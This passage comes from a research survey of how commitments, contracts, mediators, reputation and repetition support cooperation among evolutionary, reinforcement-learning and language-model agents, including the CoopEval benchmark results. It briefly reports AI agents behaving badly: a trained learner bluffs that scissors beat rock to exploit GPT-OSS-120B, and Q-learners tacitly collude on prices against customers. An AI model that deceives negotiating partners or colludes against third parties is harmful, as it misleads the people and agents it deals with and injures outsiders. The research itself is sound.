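*Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2023) models commitment without compensation or rewards, which someone would have to collect or pay. Two agents make a public joint commitment only if both are willing, and each pays an arrangement cost. Everyone then sees how they act. Observers think well of an agent that cooperates within a commitment and badly of one that defects within it, but they ignore what agents do without a commitment.

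Under Krellner and Han's rule, an agent that distrusts its partner can decline to commit and then defect without affecting its reputation. Observers need to know only that there was no commitment, so they avoid the disagreements that made cooperation collapse under stern-judging.

The simulation has 100 agents and nine strategies, which combine three rules for committing (never, always, or only with trusted partners) with three rules for cooperating (never, always, or only within a commitment). All agents start as defectors. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner a benefit b, which is 2 in the standard example. Krellner and Han varied b and the arrangement cost, along with these settings:

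| Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Chance that an observer misreads an action | 0, 1% and 5% |
| Strength of selection, s | 0.2, 1 and 5 |
| Mutation rate per step | 0.2%, 1% and 5% |

With a 1 per cent chance of misreading, a selection strength s of 1 and a 1 per cent mutation rate, agents cooperated more than 70 per cent of the time almost everywhere that b − 1 exceeded the arrangement cost. In the standard example, this condition holds when the arrangement cost is below 1 per agent. Without misreading, agents cooperated close to 90 per cent of the time. Cooperation fell when errors were frequent, selection was weak or mutation was rare, but it never disappeared.

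The most successful strategy is usually to commit only with trusted partners and to cooperate only within a commitment. With a 1 per cent error rate, about 99 per cent of observers trust an agent that keeps its commitments and about 1 per cent trust a fake committer.

Cooperation declined when the benefit, b, was very large compared with the arrangement cost. Cautious agents sometimes distrust an honest partner by mistake, and they lose more by turning that partner away when the benefit is larger. Agents that commit with anyone therefore become more common, and fake committers then exploit them. At an arrangement cost of 1, both types were more common when b was 9.5 than when it was 5.5.

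The model assumes that every agent sees every interaction and that observers, though they may misread an action, always know whether a commitment existed. Krellner and Han expect less cooperation without these assumptions. An agent that loses everyone's trust may also be unable to regain it, because nobody will make the commitment in which it could prove itself.

### Strategies the modeller leaves out

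Selection can only act on the strategies included in a model, so a short list can mislead. Two studies of free, unenforced promises illustrate this. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, Song, Shen and Han (2025) gave agents four strategies for sending and answering a signal of cooperative intent. When any agent could meet any other, promises failed to sustain cooperation unless selection was weak. Cooperation could survive on a grid of 40,000 agents that played only with their four neighbours.

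*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2025) added the four other strategies possible in the same game. On the grid, cooperation stayed high until the gain from defecting against a cooperator reached about 0.3 of the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With the original four strategies, cooperation declined quickly beyond about 0.15. Both ratios are well below that of the standard example, which is 1. One of the additions that helped, which few modellers would think to include, never signals, defects against agents that signal, and cooperates with those that don't.

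This game has only eight possible strategies because its agents send one signal, never misread it and never randomise. Language-model agents can word a promise in countless ways, or keep the letter of an agreement while doing the job badly. *Commitment & cooperation in social dilemmas with diverse individual preferences* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that commitment had a weaker effect when simulated agents varied in their propensity to cooperate.

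These models also assume enforcement. A fake committer in the 2013 model can break its promise to cooperate but not its promise to pay. Han and colleagues note that if proposers receive compensation only with probability p, the expected compensation, pt, must meet the condition that t met before. With an arrangement cost of 0.25 and a one-in-two chance of payment, t must exceed about 2.4. If fake committers can always refuse to pay, no amount of compensation is enough. Song and Han likewise assume that their institution can see who kept an agreement and can pay rewards at no cost beyond the rewards themselves.

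## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

The agents in an evolutionary simulation choose from a fixed list of strategies, but a reinforcement learner develops its own by trial and error. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected and less likely if it earned less. When several agents learn together, each treats the others as part of its environment, so that environment changes as they learn. Suppose A learns that defecting earns 3 because B cooperates. If B then learns to defect as well, defecting earns A only 1, and A's estimates are out of date. This makes it hard to learn the value of an agreement, which depends on how the other agents will behave under it, because they are still learning that.

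### Contracts that bind actions

Early work let agents promise particular actions. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) used a game in which three players start with five chips each and take turns giving away or discarding one. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and tied players share it. Two players who exchange chips can shut out the third and get 1/2 each, but each would rather receive chips without giving any. Agents that learned independently soon discarded all their chips, so each got 1/3.

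Hughes and colleagues then let each player name a partner, the action it wanted from that partner and the action it promised in return. If two players' offers matched, they formed a contract, and the environment blocked both from taking any other action. Two learners that could sign contracts consistently shared the prize when the third player couldn't. When all three could sign, they competed to form a pair. Because the prize was fixed, any pair's cooperation came at the third player's expense.

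In a second version, an agent that signed had six time steps to keep its promise or lose 1. Agents that start from scratch under this rule learn never to sign, because at first they act almost at random and break most contracts. Hughes and colleagues therefore made agents offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents first signed contracts to discard chips and only later contracts to exchange them. They gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because some agents still broke their promises.

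Agents won't sign such contracts to do unpaid work for others, so later researchers turned to contracts with payments.

### Contracts that move rewards

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents on five games. They fixed the form of the contract in each game, and the proposing agent chose only the size of the payment, θ.

| Game | The dilemma | The contract | Range of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
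| Prisoner's dilemma | Each of n agents gets n if all cooperate and 1 if all defect; in a mixed group, defectors get n + 1 and cooperators 0 | A defector pays θ, which the others share | 0 to n |
| Public goods | Agents invest up to 1 each and share the total equally after it grows by 20 per cent | An agent pays the others θ for each unit it doesn't invest | 0 to 1.2 |
| Harvest | Apples grow back faster near other apples, so eating too many now leaves fewer later | An agent pays the others θ for taking an apple with fewer than four others nearby | 0 to 10 |
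| Cleanup | Apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing | The others pay the cleaner θ for each piece of waste removed | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | An ambulance loses 100 per time step behind cars that lose 1 each | When the ambulance crosses the merge, it pays each car behind it θ per unit of distance, and cars ahead pay it at the same rate | 0 to 100 |

With two agents, the first game is the standard example, where a payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. With four or eight agents, even the largest allowed payment doesn't make cooperation dominant, because an agent still gains at least 1 by defecting when exactly one other agent defects. Universal cooperation is still an equilibrium when the payment is above 1, but the agents have to learn to coordinate on it. In the public goods game, an agent gets back 60 per cent of its own investment in a pair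 and 15 per cent in a group of eight, so the payment must exceed 0.4 and 0.85 respectively.

Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts with three alternatives. In joint training, a single controller chooses every agent's action to maximise the total reward. In separate training, each agent maximises its own reward without contracts. In the third, agents can give reward away during play.

In the first experiments, agents with contracts learned everything at once using a standard algorithm. They achieved the best total reward, or close to it, in the prisoner's dilemma, but fell short in Harvest and in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Early in training, agents play badly under every contract, so a proposer can give up on a good contract before the others have learned how to respond to it.

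Their improved method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), trains agents in two phases. For the first nine tenths of training, the program imposes random contracts so that agents learn to play under the whole range of contracts. In the second phase, it freezes that behaviour, and the agents learn only which contracts to propose and accept. As with the forced offers of Hughes and colleagues, agents experience contracts before they can judge them. During the second phase, the program counts the answers of at most two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. This makes contracts easier to explore in large groups, but departs from the theorem's assumption of unanimous acceptance.

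MOCA reached the highest possible total reward in the prisoner's dilemma at all three group sizes. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, it usually did at least as well as joint training and often much better. MOCA can outperform joint training because joint training uses a single controller, which has to search a set of action combinations that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The two exceptions were Harvest with two agents and the public goods game. In Harvest, separate training did best. The field is large enough that two agents hardly get in each other's way, so there is little for a contract to fix. In the public goods game, joint training beat MOCA, especially in larger groups, but didn't beat plain contract training. Learning to invest everything is much easier than learning the right response to every possible contract. Plain training could concentrate on promising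 contracts early, while MOCA spent most of its time on random ones.

By choosing the form of the contract, its designer solves much of the problem for the agents. A designer who offers a payment for cleaning, for example, has already worked out that the group needs somebody to clean. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that agents in this line of research only bargain over the parameter of a fixed contract, and that a later extension to Minecraft was still limited to changing rewards. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) addresses a different problem, the uneven division of the gains. It offers the same simple contract to agents that differ from one another, and aims to give them comparable benefits without lowering the total.

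### Training a mediator

Ivanov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a mediator alongside the agents. The mediator's reward is the sum of its clients' rewards, and it learns a separate plan for each possible set of clients.

In a prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time. When a mediator was available, agents delegated to it about 96 per cent of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate on behalf of both agents when both delegated, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegated alone.

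With three agents, maximising the clients' total was no longer enough. In the pool from the theory of mediators, the third agent stayed out and took advantage of the two clients, as the theory predicts.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two conditions to keep agents willing to delegate:

- A client must expect at least as much as it would get by leaving.
- An agent outside must not expect more than it would get by joining.

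The program estimates what each agent would get as a client of the mediator and as an outsider. If a client would do better by leaving, the program gives that client's reward more weight in the mediator's objective. If an outsider would lose by joining, the program subtracts part of the outsider's reward from the objective, so the mediator contributes less often when some agents stay out.

The mediator can deter a holdout while still contributing some of the time. If it contributes for two clients three times in four, the third agent averages 2 by staying out, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator contributed 77 per cent of the time in this situation. The table shows the share of the possible gain that each group achieved.

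| Agents | Growth of the pool | No mediator | Mediator maximising its clients' total | Mediator with both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 times | 1% | 65% | 89% |
| 10 | 2 times | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 25 | 5 times | 0% | 1% | 82% |

The conditions also help when the highest total payoff requires one agent to sacrifice its own. In one game, the second agent can give up its whole payoff so that the first gets 5. A mediator that only maximised the total usually chose this outcome, so the second agent refused to delegate. With the conditions, the mediator chose the sacrifice about 40 per cent of the time and mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 2, about 60 per cent. The second agent then averaged about 1.2, compared with 1 from mutual defection, and both agents almost always delegated.

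Delegating for longer also made cooperation easier. In a ten-turn version of the three-agent pool, the mediator with both conditions secured 48 per cent of the possible gain when agents decided afresh each turn, and 99 per cent when they delegated for the whole game. An agent may accept a loss in one turn if the same decision also brings a larger gain later. In a two-step game where the first agent lost 1 in the first step and gained 2 in the second, it agreed to the first step about 1 per cent of the time when it could decide on each step separately, but delegated 99 per cent of the time when it had to delegate for both steps or neither.

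These are simple games in which Ivanov and colleagues already knew the best outcome. Training also requires access to every agent's observations and rewards, which competing firms may not want to share.

### Agreements that agents write themselves

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reran both methods in a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs lowered by 3. MOCA quickly ended in mutual defection, although Christoffersen and colleagues had reached full cooperation with it in the same game. Zhu and colleagues say this happened because MOCA couldn't find an acceptable contract without a specific contract space and hand-crafted rules. The mediator without extra conditions came second to their own method. The mediator with both conditions settled on neither cooperation nor defection, possibly because the changing weights kept shifting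 its objective. This suggests that the method is fragile, but it doesn't contradict Ivanov and colleagues' results for larger groups, since they hadn't needed the conditions in a two-agent prisoner's dilemma.

Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative that needs neither a designer to specify a contract nor a mediator to choose the moves. At each step, every agent announces an action, sees all the announcements, and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the announced actions. Otherwise, each agent acts freely.

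Agents also learn from how their proposals affect other agents. If A becomes more inclined to propose defection, B becomes less likely to commit, and A's training takes this into account. In the main version, each agent has access to the others' policies during training, while in a decentralised version, each agent estimates those policies from the others' behaviour.

Both versions reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Without an agreement, the agents still defected. They also learned to reject any plan in which they would cooperate while their partner defected, so a partner that always proposes defection can't exploit them.

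Because the agents do not pay each other, a one-step agreement is useful only if it benefits everyone in that step. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested a game in which one agent can lose 1 so that the other gains 2, and no single step benefits both. Agents that could commit to several steps learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per step.

Agents accepted each other's plans more than 99 per cent of the time in a public goods game with up to ten players. This version adds a penalty in training for proposals that would leave the proposer or any other agent worse off, so its success in larger groups is not purely the result of selfish learning. Like the earlier methods, it also relies on the environment to enforce agreements.

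### Learning norms from punishment

Agents can also enforce rules by punishing one another. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent could see all punishments. Each agent learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a built-in motivation to punish what the group punished. Shared norms emerged, but they benefited the group only under some conditions.

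In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied agents that forage for several kinds of berry, one of which is poisonous. The poison acts after a delay, so agents struggle to learn which berry harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when other agents punished them for eating it. When the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo, the group's returns rose further. They argue that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow rules in general. Because the poison harms the agent that eats it, the experiment is better evidence about how agents learn norms than about whether norms resolve social dilemmas.

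More recent studies examine whether an agent can work out a community's existing norms. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024) has agents infer norms from collective behaviour, and notes that a sanction both reveals a norm and gives agents a reason to follow it. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes an agent that compares what an institution condemns with what the community condemns. The agent learned to disobey an institution with no real authority when it was in larger groups, but tended to follow that institution when only one other agent was present.

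*NormGym* (2026) is a more demanding test in which a newcomer enters a grid world where the residents follow a hidden norm, and has to infer the norm from what they do and what they punish. The 50 norms cover access to places, individual procedures, coordination between agents and resource sharing. The designers invented norms specific to these communities, which makes it harder for a language model to succeed by recalling familiar social rules. A punishment directly shows that the community forbids a particular act, whereas compliant behaviour can only rule out some candidate norms.

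### Q-learners that remember the last round

Agents may also learn to cooperate without any added rule. Cooperation between Q-learners without memory eventually breaks down if they keep exploring. But Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners that remember both players' last moves can go from always defecting to playing win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats a successful move and changes an unsuccessful one.

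Their proof depends on optimistic starting estimates. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1 and lone defection 2.5, and the learner values each round at 0.6 of the one before. Constant defection is then worth 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. The learner starts out defecting, but it has an untested estimate of 3 for cooperating after mutual defection and 4 for cooperating after mutual cooperation. Without exploration, learning proceeds in three stages:

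1. Both agents defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2.5. Once it drops below 3, they both try cooperating.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards about 3.4.
3. Once that estimate drops below 4, they cooperate after mutual cooperation too, and keep doing so.

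The proof assumes self-play, in which both agents use the same table of estimates, so they always switch together and neither is left cooperating alone. Agents that sometimes explore still reach cooperation with high probability if exploration is rare and each update is small. When they explored 20 per cent of the time, they didn't reach cooperation. Deep Q-learners, which replace the table with a neural network, also learned win-stay, lose-shift after initial training against a random opponent.

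Win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is smaller than the discounted loss from one round of mutual defection. The standard example doesn't meet this condition, so the result doesn't apply to it. Bertrand and colleagues also cite simulations in which separate learners mostly played win-stay, lose-shift but kept changing strategy.

Cooperation of this kind can harm outsiders. If the learners set prices for competing firms, their cooperation amounts to collusion against customers. Bertrand and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised profit margins only when several competitors used them.

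### Training language models to reciprocate

Language models start with habits learned from human text, but ordinary reinforcement learning can remove their tendency to cooperate. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage. The new method adds a second term, so the weight on A's action becomes, leaving out discounting:

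A's advantage now + β × (sum of A's earlier advantages) × (B's advantage now).

The constant β sets the strength of the second term. If A has been doing better than expected, this term reinforces actions that benefit B, and if A has been doing worse, actions that harm B. So A learns to return good or bad treatment without anyone programming a strategy such as tit-for-tat.

Piche and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperated, and they lost little after the first round to agents that always defected. Without the added term, every training run ended in greedy play.

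In a harder game, two agents divide coins that are worth 10 each to one of them and 1 each to the other. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values the coins more. The agents exchange messages before proposing a split, so they can bluff. They earn the most together if they tell the truth and give all the coins to the agent that values them more. The table gives the average reward per round.

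| Training method | Reward against an agent trained the same way | Reward against an agent trained on its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both agents' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Agents trained on the sum of rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but selfish agents exploited them badly. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were much better protected against exploitation. They weren't entirely fair, and took somewhat more than half of the reward when they met unconditional cooperators.

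Piche and colleagues also tried instructing an untrained model to play like tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

The method needs both agents' advantages during training, so two competing firms would have to share information about their rewards or train against stand-ins for each other's agents. Once trained, an agent needs only what it can observe in the game.

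Piche and colleagues trained selfish learners against fixed partners to test whether a determined opponent could exploit these agents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025 that they ran with low reasoning effort, a learner began to gain an advantage after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim. Against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the selfish learners gained no such advantage and learned to cooperate.

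## Language models under four cooperation mechanisms

A language model can play any game whose rules fit in a prompt, so researchers can test the same model under several cooperation mechanisms. This is harder with a reinforcement learner, which they have to build and train for a particular mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark, CoopEval, compares repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts, using the same models and games for each. All four mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation, but the models achieved only between 23 and 80 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating.

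### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has six agents. Two of them run the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, once with reasoning (text in which a model works through a problem before answering) and once without. The others are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a 2024 version of GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. Each agent's instruction was to maximise its own total points. The agents played every possible match-up, including against copies of themselves, in four games:

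- The prisoner's dilemma has the standard payoffs.
- In the public goods game, three agents each keep 1 point or contribute it to a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. A contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own point.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that number. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each agent gains by slightly undercutting the other, which leads both down to 2.
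- In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest 4 more points with another, whose business quadruples the money. The second agent decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, but the second can get 20 by keeping everything.

Under repetition, the same agents keep playing each other with a continuation probability of 0.8 and see the last three rounds. The program always plays 15 rounds and gives later ones less weight, which avoids the noise of random endings. Under reputation, agents change partners every round. Each agent sees its partner's recent games and, in a fuller version, the records of that partner's earlier partners.

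For mediators and contracts, the agents choose one of their own proposals by approval vote and then decide whether to use it. A mediator's plan depends only on how many agents delegate to it. A contract attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if everyone signs.

### Scores with and without a mechanism

Without a mechanism, the recent models defected in nearly every game. Only GPT-4o cooperated much, about half the time in three of the games and a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Earlier studies had attributed such selfishness to reasoning, but Tewolde and colleagues found that the non-reasoning models they tested defected too. They speculate that this is because developers now train all models on text produced by reasoning models.

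The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, this score equals the share of cooperative moves.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
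| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts had the best average mainly because of the public goods game. They did almost the same as mediators in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game.

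The results for repetition are nearly the reverse of what theory suggests. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation once the continuation probability reaches 1/4 in the traveller's dilemma, 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 5/8 in the trust game. A probability of 0.8 is enough for all four, but the models did best in the trust game, which has the highest threshold, and poorly in the traveller's dilemma, which has the lowest. One reason is that GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so there was no cooperation to sustain. The trust game may be easier because only one of its players gains by defecting against a cooperator.

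### When the better-paid models spread

The averages treat all six agents as equally common, but users may switch to whichever model earns the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more become more common. All six agents start with equal shares. At each step, the program multiplies each agent's share by e^(0.1 × payoff), using its average payoff against the current population, and then rescales the shares to sum to 1. If one agent earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's therefore grows by about 10.5 per cent per step. Over 1,000 steps, a steady lead of 0.05 points makes an agent about 150 times as common as the other.

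| Mechanism | Score with equal shares | Score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this simulation for reputation, because agents there play in mixed groups and not in fixed match-ups.

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o earns less than the others and disappears, and most of the remaining cooperation is lost with it. With a good mediator, agents that delegate to it earn more with each other than a defector earns against them, so they spread. They then meet each other more often and earn still more.

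This simulation changes only how common each of the six agents is, and the models themselves don't learn. The high scores therefore show that some of the agents cooperate almost fully with one another, but not that a population could resist a new model trained to exploit the mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Why contracts did better than mediators

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what has changed and what to do about it. A contract states the new payments, and a good one makes cooperation a dominant strategy, so an agent doesn't need to predict what its partner will do. Under repetition or reputation, each agent has to work out its own strategy and guess how others will respond.

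Contracts and mediators also need only one good proposal. In most cases, every agent approved at least one proposal between 70 and 90 per cent of the time, and the agents then signed the winning contract even more often, so the mutual refusal that theory allows was uncommon. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as did 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was difficult for every model except Claude, which succeeded 83 per cent of the time, while the others succeeded 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

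After the vote, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator, even when it made delegating at least as good as any other move. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was dominant but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". With mediators, GPT-4o scored 0.24 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.58, while the other four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87.

One agent's mistake can also do more damage under a mediator than under a good contract. A mediator designed to punish holdouts responds to the mistake by no longer contributing on behalf of the other agents, while under a good contract those agents still do best by contributing. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 0.47 and 0.88 in the public goods game.

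The average score under contracts can be high even when the split is very uneven, because payments between agents cancel out in the average. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. But Claude's average varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 0.62.

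### Why reputation did badly

In theory, a fuller record should help agents punish defectors without punishing each other, but it produced less cooperation than the simple one. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information was too much for the models to use well. They also varied the mechanisms' settings in the prisoner's dilemma, with these scores:

| Rounds of history | Continuation probability | Repetition | Partner's record | Fuller record |
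|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The fuller record did better in two of these five settings and worse in three, so this game shows little sign of a difference. Most of the overall gap comes from the trust game, where the scores were 0.67 and 0.43. The evidence that fuller records do harm is therefore fairly weak, but they clearly didn't help, contrary to theory.

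Reputation did much worse than repetition in every setting. With the simple record, cooperation even fell as future rounds became more likely, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time. In later rounds, agents defected at least 80 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record brought little benefit.

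The agents seem to have had no shared idea of what a record meant. They mentioned uncertainty about other agents in their reasoning for 58 per cent of reputation decisions, far more than under any other mechanism. Tewolde notes that they had no way to agree on a norm for judging one another, such as the stern-judging rule. However, in a fifth game, the stag hunt, where an agent's best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, reputation with the simple record raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 4.96 out of 5. The models may be able to use records to coordinate when nobody is tempted to defect, but not to deter defection.

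### How far the ranking can be trusted

CoopEval's program enforces the rules for free. Contract payments always go through and mediators always act as specified, so the 0.80 result for contracts assumes perfect enforcement. Repetition reached 0.59 without an enforcer. The gap might be much smaller on a platform that had to pay for enforcement, or whose agents could refuse to pay each other.

Tewolde also warns that the benchmark compares particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. Voting, for example, spares the agents the problem of choosing among several similar contracts. A reputation system with an explicit norm could do better than the two in the benchmark.

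Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times. Although there were more than 50,000 decisions in total, results from single match-ups may not be statistically significant, so Tewolde and colleagues rely on averages over many combinations. The large differences between mechanisms are much more reliable than the rankings of individual models. The averages also depend on the choice of models, since Gemini 3 Flash counts twice and GPT-4o is much weaker than the rest.

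The games are also famous, and although the prompts used neutral labels, Gemini 3 Flash identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" in one published response. The models performed best in that game overall, perhaps because it appeared so often in their training data. A business negotiation that poses the same problem in unfamiliar terms could be harder. Newer models have also superseded all six agents.

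### What models do when the game repeats

CoopEval mostly records outcomes. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model directly what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They repeated every question 50 times, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector, 0 for a lone cooperator and 1 for mutual defection.

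All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation. Four always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 82 per cent of the time. After a partner had exploited them, four always defected, while Llama 3.3 still cooperated about a quarter of the time. The models differed mainly in how they recovered from a breakdown. GPT-4o never cooperated again after any defection. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only if its partner had just exploited it, a strategy called Forgiver.

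Forgiver won 12 of 15 tournaments among the models' strategies, but it has the same weakness as win-stay, lose-shift. A player who always defects against it gets payoffs that alternate between 5 and 1, which is slightly better than mutual cooperation if the game might end. When the game had a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama were equilibria.

Claude and Llama played the same way whether the chance of the game ending was 1 per cent or 50 per cent, while Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations as that chance rose. When the models knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, all of them cooperated for the first nine, and only GPT-5 defected in the tenth. None followed backward induction, which implies defecting in every round.

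In Pal and colleagues' study, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected almost constantly when the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" was added to the prompt. CoopEval gave its agents a very similar instruction, yet they still cooperated in 77 per cent of moves under repetition. The two studies used different versions of most models, and Pal and colleagues asked for a one-letter answer with no explanation. CoopEval also told its agents that others would see each move and that it might influence their later decisions. This reminder may have led the models to consider retaliation, but neither study tested its effect separately.

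Models from different developers and generations have long played this game differently. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found in *Nicer than Humans* that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. Singh (2025) found in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* that language models did about as well as the best of the 240 classic strategies they faced in a tournament. These models tended to start by cooperating, retaliate when provoked and forgive some defections, as did most of the models that Pal and colleagues tested.

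### Longer memories can reduce cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra memory can be harmful, even though an agent could ignore older rounds. Each of seven open models played copies of itself for up to 500 rounds, with a continuation probability of 0.99, in the same four types of game as CoopEval. The number of past rounds the agents could see varied from none to 80. Two of CoopEval's authors also worked on this study.

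Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 75 per cent of the time when it saw two past rounds and 4 per cent when it saw 80. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51 to 10 per cent. But in the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly with any history from one round to 80. Of the other two, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92 per cent with two rounds to 21 per cent with 80, and Mistral-7B fell from 97 to 85 per cent. CoopEval likewise found that memory length had no clear effect on cooperation under repetition in that game, though it compared only two, three and four rounds.

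Liu and colleagues argue that the content of the history matters more than its length. In the trust game, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially even though the prompts were as long as before, which rules out length alone as the cause of the drop in cooperation. The result doesn't show that the models were wrong to defect, since an agent that reciprocates should cooperate more when its partner appears to have cooperated consistently.

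Reasoning often made the problem worse. In the most extreme case, with 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 cooperated every time when it answered immediately but 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. In CoopEval, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same under repetition with reasoning (0.63) and without it (0.65). CoopEval's agents saw only three past rounds, so they had fewer old defections to reason about.

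Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent in that game and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which wasn't in its training data. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever the other players do. Because it played against copies of itself, the results don't show whether it would resist exploitation.

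### Stakes and language

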